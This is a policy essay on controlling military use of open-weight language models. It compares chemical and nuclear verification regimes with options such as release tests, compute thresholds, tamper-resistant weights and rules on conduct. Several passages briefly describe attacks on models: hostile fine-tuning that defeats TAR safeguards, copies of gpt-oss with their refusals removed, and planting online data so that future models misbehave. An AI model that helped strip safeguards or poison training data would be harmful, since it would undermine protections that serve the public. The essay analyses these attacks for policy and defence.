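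The Chemical Weapons Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement and military purposes that don't rely on toxicity as a method of warfare. An air force may use a poisonous rocket fuel, for example. This boundary is much easier to defend than one between civilian and military AI because it prohibits only a single method of warfare, which most governments had already condemned. "Military use" of a language model includes both managing medical records and selecting targets, and governments have not agreed that all of it is wrong.

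Quantity matters a great deal, because a chemical stockpile far larger than any factory needs is evidence of intent. Under the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, states declare relevant chemicals and plants within 30 days of joining and update the declarations every year. Inspectors visit declared sites, and the strictest rules apply to chemicals on the first of three lists. Each state must also make violations a crime for everyone on its territory and for its own citizens abroad.

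Any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member state, including at undeclared sites. The inspected government may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border, and it may shield secrets unrelated to the treaty. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the power was more of a threat than a routine check. Members have used other remedies, such as suspending Syria's voting rights in 2021 after investigators concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons.

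A file gives inspectors much less to work with. The same copy of a model can serve a hospital or a military headquarters, so inspectors learn little about its purpose from counting copies. Fine-tuning can run on an ordinary server, which leaves no special plant to declare. Twelve hours is ample time to hide the evidence, because a technician needs only seconds to move or delete the small file that LoRA fine-tuning produces.

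### Nuclear accounting and the submarine clause

Nuclear inspections rely even more heavily on quantity. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA checks, known as safeguards, on their peaceful nuclear activities. The model safeguards agreement, reproduced by FAS, calls for timely detection when a significant quantity of material is diverted to weapons "or for purposes unknown". Inspectors therefore have to show only that plutonium is missing, not what the state did with it.

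The basic method is material accountancy, which works like a bank statement:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

MUF stands for material unaccounted for. If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40, ships 30 and has 102 left, its MUF is 8 kilograms. The IAEA treats that amount as roughly enough for one bomb. Measurement errors make the result uncertain, so the agency must also report how accurate its figures are.

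Material accounting can't detect the copying of a file. If a company holds one copy of a model and someone secretly makes another, the company still has one copy. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0, so the accounts balance. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make a similar point about use in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, observing that one model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory".

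Nuclear safeguards also contain the closest existing parallel to a military exemption for AI. The NPT bans nuclear explosives, but not all military uses of nuclear material, and a submarine reactor is permitted. Paragraph 14 of the model agreement lets a state take material out of safeguards for such a use, under several conditions:

- The state tells the IAEA about the activity and confirms that it has not promised to use that material only for peaceful purposes.
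- It promises not to make nuclear explosives from the material in the meantime.
- It keeps the agency informed of the total amount and composition of the exempt material.
- Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA must agree to the arrangement, but its agreement covers only matters such as timing and reporting. That agreement may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The agency's Director General had originally proposed requiring its Board of Governors to approve such exemptions, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2023).

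Even with these conditions, the clause is contentious. Australia plans to buy eight nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, its 2021 partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States. *Agenda item 11* (Australian Embassy, Vienna, 2026) reports that Australia was still negotiating its arrangement with the IAEA almost five years after the partners announced the plan. In a statement from the embassy, the partners argue that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval reactors and that the agency will still meet its technical objectives. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, says the submarine programmes of Australia, Brazil and South Korea will exploit critical weaknesses in the system, and estimates that several thousand kilograms of uranium are at stake.

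A military exemption for nuclear material worries experts even when the IAEA knows how much material is leaving safeguards and expects it back. An exemption for AI would have neither check. A state could copy a model from a civilian server to a military one in an afternoon without telling anyone, and the original would stay on the civilian server.

### One model under three treaty texts

Suppose a company in state A trains a language model for civilian customers, passes the required safety tests and publishes the weights. The army of state B downloads them, fine-tunes the model on field manuals and intelligence reports, and uses it to suggest targets. Both states have signed the same AI treaty. Whether anyone has broken it depends on which of these clauses it contains:

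- Exemption: "This treaty does not apply to models used only for military purposes."
- Developer's duty: "Each party shall require developers to ensure that their civilian models are used only for civilian purposes."
- Ban on military use: "No party shall put a civilian model to military use."

| Clause | Who is in breach | Who could know | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Nobody | State B, which need not tell anyone | None |
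| Developer's duty | The company, if "ensure" means guarantee; otherwise probably nobody | State B; the company only if the project becomes public | State A can punish the company or restrict its next release |
| Ban on military use | State B | State B; others through papers, leaks or captured equipment | Complaint, loss of treaty rights or referral to the United Nations |

The company complied with the treaty, and the military exemption puts the army's version outside it. The EU's AI Act has a similar exclusion for systems used only for military purposes. The base model wouldn't qualify because it has millions of civilian users, but the army's separate, fine-tuned file could, because the army can reserve it for its own use. State B could also use the exemption to avoid the safety tests by calling a new training run military, then hand the finished model to its civilian companies. To cover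 such a model, the treaty would need something like the nuclear rule on material returned to civilian use, and a way to detect the model's return.

The developer's duty puts the blame on the wrong party, because the army that converted the model has broken no rule, whether "ensure" means guarantee or something weaker. A developer gives up control over later use when it publishes a model. If "ensure" means guarantee, the company therefore breached its duty when the army began its work, and arguably when the company posted the weights. No company could safely publish a model on those terms, and a rule about use would in effect ban open release. A court might instead follow the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which in 2011 interpreted a state's responsibility "to ensure" as a duty to make its best efforts, without a guarantee of success. On that reading,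 a licence that forbids military use might be enough, although Llama's licence did not stop the PLA's researchers.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also uses the word "ensure", but it requires each state to take the measures needed to control chemicals in places under its own jurisdiction. A software company cannot inspect a foreign headquarters the way a government can inspect a factory on its own territory.

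Under the ban on military use, state B is the violator, and a treaty could back the ban with remedies like those in the chemical convention. But its drafters would have to define "civilian model". If the definition depends on the developer's stated purpose, a company can avoid the label by releasing a model for any purpose, as the Apache 2.0 licence already allows. A definition based on descent would bar every later model built on civilian weights from military use, and inspectors would need provenance tests that armies can prevent them from running.

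The ban would also apply well beyond the PLA. The United States would have to give up Defense Llama, and Hanwha Systems could not supply South Korea's forces with a model built on Qwen. Rich states could train military models from scratch instead, but poorer ones could not. Few governments would accept these terms, and those that did would be relying on their rivals' promises to comply.

A treaty might also attach its safety duties to training, but the army would escape them even without an exemption. Suppose the duties begin at 10^25 operations, the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. The company in state A exceeds that threshold and must test its model. A fine-tuning job the size of ChatBIT's takes roughly 800,000 times fewer operations, so state B's army could repeat it every day for more than 2,000 years before reaching the threshold. The company's tests would not cover the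 army's changes.

The drafters could close this gap by counting the computing used to train the base model together with the army's own. The army would then have a duty to test its version, but other states would have to know the version existed to enforce that duty, and a military exemption would remove it anyway.

### What use-based rules can still do

Defenders of use-based rules can reply that a state's duties need not depend on where its software came from. If state B promises that no AI system will launch a nuclear weapon without a human decision, it breaks that promise whether the system runs on Llama, Qwen or a model of its own. Similarly, under the laws of war, a commander who orders an unlawful attack is responsible for it no matter who made the weapon. A state can also enforce the promise on its own forces through military orders, legal advisers, purchasing rules and courts, so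 the promise may change an army's behaviour even without foreign inspections.

States have accepted many limits that they could not fully check. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification is. START I, the 1991 agreement on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, scored 58.69, and the INF Treaty scored 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82, yet most of the world's states belong to it and no government openly claims a right to biological weapons.

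The scores measure the design of the treaties, though, not compliance. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which shows that a norm can stigmatize a weapon without eliminating it. Wan and colleagues also chose how much each factor counts in the scores, so small differences between scores mean little. They conclude that reporting duties would be easier to carry over to AI than deep access to systems and training data.

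The 1925 Geneva Protocol is a better precedent for a rule about conduct. It banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession, and it had no inspectors. The main powers in Europe held large stocks of gas throughout the Second World War and did not use them on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation probably mattered at least as much as the treaty, because Italy had used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not respond with gas. Gas attacks also leave victims and residue as evidence, while a military strike may leave no sign that a language model drafted the target list.

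Dodge and Hochberg reject AI arms control altogether. They argue that American institutions would obey a treaty while China's leaders ignored it, so any agreement would favour China. This is a serious objection to unverifiable limits on useful capabilities, such as a ban on all military use of civilian models, because an army that complied could fall behind one that cheated. The objection is weaker for narrow promises that a state has its own reasons to keep. No government wants a faulty model to start a nuclear war, so each has reason to keep a promise to guard against that even if its rival breaks the same promise. Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China access to advanced chips and software, but this would do nothing about weights that the PLA already has.

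The defence therefore succeeds for rules that forbid particular conduct, and open release does them little direct harm. Vaynman and Volpe similarly suggested that states manage behaviour when they cannot limit a technology, but acknowledged that others can then respond only after the damage is done. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recommends starting with confidence-building measures, in which governments explain what they are doing without accepting limits. Such measures could make a promise about conduct somewhat more credible, but a government could still leave out the projects its rivals most want to know about.

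Open release undermines a treaty that requires safety tests for civilian AI models but exempts military ones. A foreign army's use of a published model becomes exempt as soon as the army adopts it, whereas a promise about conduct would still bind the army's state directly. Other states would have no right to ask about the change and, because the weights are public, usually no way to notice it.

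## Other ways to draw the rule

Negotiators could regulate a step earlier than military use, such as training a model or publishing its weights, or a later one, such as the decision to attack a target. Governments could also leave publication unrestricted and watch for signs of danger.

| Approach | What it regulates | How others could check | Models already published | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
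| Tests before release | Publication of weights | Download the model and test it | Stay available | Ordinary military skills would pass |
| Rules for all large training runs | Training, by armies as well as companies | Track chips and monitor data centers | Stay available | Small models escape |
| Weights that resist retraining | What fine-tuning can add | Try to break a published copy | Stay available | Works only for narrow subjects |
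| Separate military models | What armies may build on | Purchasing records, mostly at home | Armies must stop using them | Expensive, and hard to check abroad |
| Rules on conduct or effects | What armies do | Wreckage, leaks and official statements | Covered | Much of the use is invisible |
| Free release with monitoring | Nothing at first | Test new models and track their progress | Stay available | Evidence may come too late |

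Only the two approaches that bind armed forces directly, separation and conduct rules, apply to weights that are already public.

### Tests before release

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) proposed a tiered system in which developers must show that a model is safe enough before they publish its weights. Most models would remain free to download. If a model exceeded a set level of risk but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could get it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Other researchers might query the model in a sealed environment without receiving the weights. Developers would not have to withdraw existing models, many of which might count as low-risk.

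A useful test has to cover what a model could do after retraining. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. The company delayed the release in July 2025, fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, and published the model after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Users also posted hundreds of copies of gpt-oss with its refusals removed.

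Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that release decisions can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. That is a good reason to test whether models help with such weapons, but ChatBIT's base model would probably have passed those tests. Summarising foreign news for an intelligence officer takes the same skills as summarising it for a bank, so a test strict enough to block models that could do the intelligence work would block nearly every useful model. Release tests could do more against cyber attack, because a model that builds complete exploits is easier to identify as dangerous.

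Tests in only one country would leave the other country's models available. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper therefore argued for US-Chinese cooperation in The Wire China in June 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to further talks on AI. Their main argument is that open weights are unusually easy to check, because researchers in either country can download a published model and test whether it meets an agreed standard without trusting the developer.

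Both governments also want open models to thrive and have begun to examine their risks. A Chinese think tank with government ties has tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models from DeepSeek. Loke and Casper would start with a technical working group, which might later agree on shared standards. They acknowledge that either side may be tempted to use safety standards against the other in their wider rivalry.

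The argument about checking is sound, but by the time a Chinese laboratory shows that an American model breaks the standard, any army can already download the weights. The finding could still support a complaint and put pressure on the developer over its next release.

Beijing may restrict releases for its own reasons. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, described meetings between Chinese officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The officials discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open, though the limits might apply only to future models. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed three tiers. Developers would only have to register basic open-source tools, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most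 sensitive models would either stay unpublished or be kept inside China.

On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). US export law takes nearly the opposite approach. It exempts published weights, and in June the Commerce Department tried to control access to Anthropic's hosted models. The Chinese controls would not necessarily end open release. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October.

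Controls of this kind would restrict foreign armed forces without affecting the PLA. South Korea's Hanwha Systems might lose access to future Qwen models for projects like SALUTE, while Chinese units could still obtain them in China.

### The same rules for every large training run

A treaty could cover all training above a certain size, whoever does it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that wants to stop the race towards superhuman AI, drafted an agreement like this in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and bind governments as well as companies, so a state could not avoid the rules by calling a training run military.

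Inspectors would track AI chips and monitor the data centers that hold them. They would need to know how much computing a run used, but not what the model was for, so they could learn less about military plans than inspectors who read an army's queries. But they would still need access to military data centers, and a state that feared spying might refuse.

Gupta and Reddie (2026) object in *The LLM Mirage* that computing power is a poor measure of military danger. Ukraine's forces use models with only millions of weights, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. These run on small Nvidia computers with roughly a fourteenth of the power of the company's H200 data-center chip. A Chinese dataset called Zhousidun is used to train models that pick out radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Neither kind of model requires a training run large enough for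 the draft agreement to cover.

Gupta and Reddie add that thresholds change easily when governments have not agreed on what harm they are trying to prevent. The Trump administration dropped the January 2025 controls on chips and weights, and in December 2025 it allowed sales of H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

The objection is persuasive for drones but weaker for planning, intelligence analysis and cyber operations, which benefit from large general models. A limit on training would slow the supply of those models to every army. But it would not stop armies from adapting existing weights, because fine-tuning on ChatBIT's scale falls far below the proposed limit. The limit would also halt civilian progress at the same point, so its drawbacks are much greater than those of a safety test.

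### Weights that resist harmful retraining

A technical alternative is to publish weights that are hard to adapt for a forbidden purpose. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, discusses several methods. Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates hostile fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attacks fail. Deep-Lock would encrypt the weights so that only people with a key could modify the model. Özcan and colleagues consider all three immature and note doubts about whether unlearning removes knowledge permanently.

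TAR's developers reported in 2024 that its protection survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Another group then found that small changes to the attackers' settings could defeat it. A safeguard that survives the attacks its developers tried may fail against others, and an army can keep trying new attacks on its own computers.

Filtering the training data has produced stronger results, because a model cannot easily recover knowledge it never had. For the 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from the text they used to train models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material. That was more than ten times better than earlier methods applied after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the filtered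 models could still use the missing information when the researchers included it in a question.

The formula used earlier for training costs puts the scale of that attack in perspective:

C ≈ 6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations

This is about the same as the estimate for ChatBIT, or roughly a day of computing on one A100 chip. Resisting that much computing is meaningful protection against an individual with little money, but a state could afford thousands of times as much and could also supply better data.

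General military skill is harder to filter out of training data than knowledge of pathogens. Dangerous biology appears in a fairly small set of specialised documents, so a developer can remove them and keep a useful model. The skills a military staff needs, such as summarising, translating, planning and programming, appear throughout almost all the training data, and civilian customers want the model for them. A developer could filter out field manuals, but an army has its own copies. It could fine-tune the model on them or, more simply, attach them to each question, as SALUTE's developers tried.

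Outsiders can check these safeguards by attacking the published weights. The safeguards suit a treaty aimed at a few catastrophic abilities, but would have made little difference to ChatBIT.

### Separate models for armed forces

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that armed forces may need models that do not depend on commercial ones. It focuses mainly on intelligence, surveillance and targeting, which it says receive too little attention in debates about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

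Part of their case is that commercial models threaten privacy. These models learn from personal information that developers collect from websites or buy from data brokers, and an enemy could use them to identify and track people. As a warning, they cite Lavender and Gospel, systems that Israel has used to select targets in Gaza, though neither is built on a general-purpose model.

They also argue that commercial models give enemies a way into military systems. Anyone can post text online, so an attacker can plant material that makes a future model misbehave in particular situations. Armed forces normally trace the parts of a safety-critical system back to their source, but cannot do this for the data and human labour behind a commercial model.

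Khlaaf, West and Whittaker recommend removing personal data from commercial models, requiring traceability for military AI, and studying whether exclusively military models would be feasible and more accurate. They caution that such models could still make mistakes and that attackers could still learn about them from their outputs.

Building such a model from scratch would cost far more than adapting a published one, and newer general models might soon overtake it, as Llama 3 overtook TRACLM. Khlaaf and colleagues can reply that narrow models often do better at particular tasks. That argument is good for recognising ships in photographs but weaker for staff work that covers many subjects.

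A treaty requiring separation would have the same problems as a ban on military use of civilian models. Separation makes more sense as a purchasing policy, because a defense ministry can demand records from its own suppliers, and separation protects its systems from planted data even if its rivals don't adopt it.

Khlaaf and colleagues are less convincing when they call restrictions on publishing weights futile because attackers can copy closed models through their outputs. One study they cite, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, describes an attack that copies only part of a model, which is much less useful than the whole. Distillation is a more serious threat, but it also copies less of a model than downloading its weights does.

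### Rules about conduct and effects

Gupta and Reddie would replace computing thresholds with a definition of "AI weaponization" that applies to models of any size. A system meets the definition if someone intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain a decisive advantage in conflict, or to help substantially with either. A system that is already capable of any of these also meets it, whatever its developer intended.

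They base this on the law of armed conflict, which regulates weapons largely according to their effects and how armies use them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires member states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. But each state conducts its own reviews and need not publish them, so rivals learn little from them.

Gupta and Reddie propose measuring capability with tests that specify the data, scoring, operating conditions and hardware. A test of target recognition, for example, might use aerial photographs and measure how many targets a system finds, and how many it reports falsely, when its sensors work poorly. CAISI would design the tests, and a secure national computing facility would run them. The US government would then adjust its export controls as smaller models or weaker chips became capable of dangerous tasks.

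The definition is hard to apply to an open-weight model. It includes dangerous abilities that someone could add with "trivial modification" but excludes a crop-monitoring system that needs substantial retraining before it can find military targets. Fine-tuning on the scale of ChatBIT's costs only about $50 in computing, but it also requires data and skill. If that counts as trivial, many general-purpose models might qualify as weapons on the day of release; otherwise, the definition applies only after an army has modified the model in private.

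A rule limited to conduct avoids that difficulty. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China said in its account of the talks that AI should remain "always under human control" (quoted in Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The new understanding appears broader than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

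The exact scope of the agreement between Trump and Xi is unclear. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent's remarks to CNBC. He first mentioned "any military decisions", then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A single drone strike might fall under the first phrase but not the second. An officer who has one minute to approve each target is also "involved" but has little control. Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

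A promise of this kind does not depend on a responsible supplier or a record of a transfer, two of the four conditions for a use-based boundary that open release undermines. Other states would still have trouble checking it, because someone could easily create a log afterwards showing that an officer approved a strike. The understanding is best seen as a starting point for more specific promises, such as a minimum time for human review or an exchange of information after accidents.

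### Free release with monitoring

NTIA recommended in 2024 that the US government monitor open models instead of restricting them. The government would collect evidence through research and, where appropriate, compulsory audits and disclosures. It would then evaluate the evidence, partly by measuring how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones. If the danger grew, it could restrict access to models or take other measures. NTIA wanted officials to consider only marginal risk, meaning the danger that published weights add beyond that already posed by closed models, search engines and other technology.

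This approach gives governments some warning because open models lag behind closed ones. If the lag is seven months, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model in January could be available for download by August. Governments would have that time to repair software or prepare defenses. However, they would learn little about what foreign armies were building. NTIA also conceded that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might emerge only after developers had built or released the models.

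NTIA bases its case for waiting on the benefits of openness. Published weights let universities, small companies and poorer countries work with models they could not afford to train, and let users keep their data private. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues cite a GitHub report that counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the site in 2024, almost twice as many as in 2023. The report also noted a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Özcan and colleagues caution that few studies have directly measured the economic effect of open-weight models.

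Openness also limits the power of a few companies and governments over everyone else. A hospital or foreign ministry that ran downloaded weights would not have lost its system when Anthropic disabled Mythos and Fable in June 2026. Independent researchers can also examine an open model for faults that its developer missed or did not disclose. These benefits are a strong argument for having good open models, but they do not show that every model should be open. Publishing weights does less to spread the ability to train large models, which remains with a small number of companies that can stop publishing at any time.

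Companies with a stake in open models have made this argument in Washington. In a July 2026 letter, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and others warned that "premature restrictions" could weaken competition and drive users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Palantir sells software to armed forces. Their warning about Chinese systems is still plausible, since American companies already use them widely.

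US policy on releasing open-weight models is now even looser than NTIA suggested. The White House's voluntary review of new models exempts open-weight models made by American companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The administration's list of 15 technologies critical to national security also omits open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). By mid-October, Washington had no general ban on Chinese open models, and *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mix of procurement bans, defenses against distillation and support for American competitors. In November, the joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China also recommended building an American alternative.

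The exemption may not be permanent. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) cites people familiar with the framework who said open-weight models could face review later if their abilities jumped. NTIA's plan depended on noticing such a jump early, which is harder when open models are exempt from testing before release.
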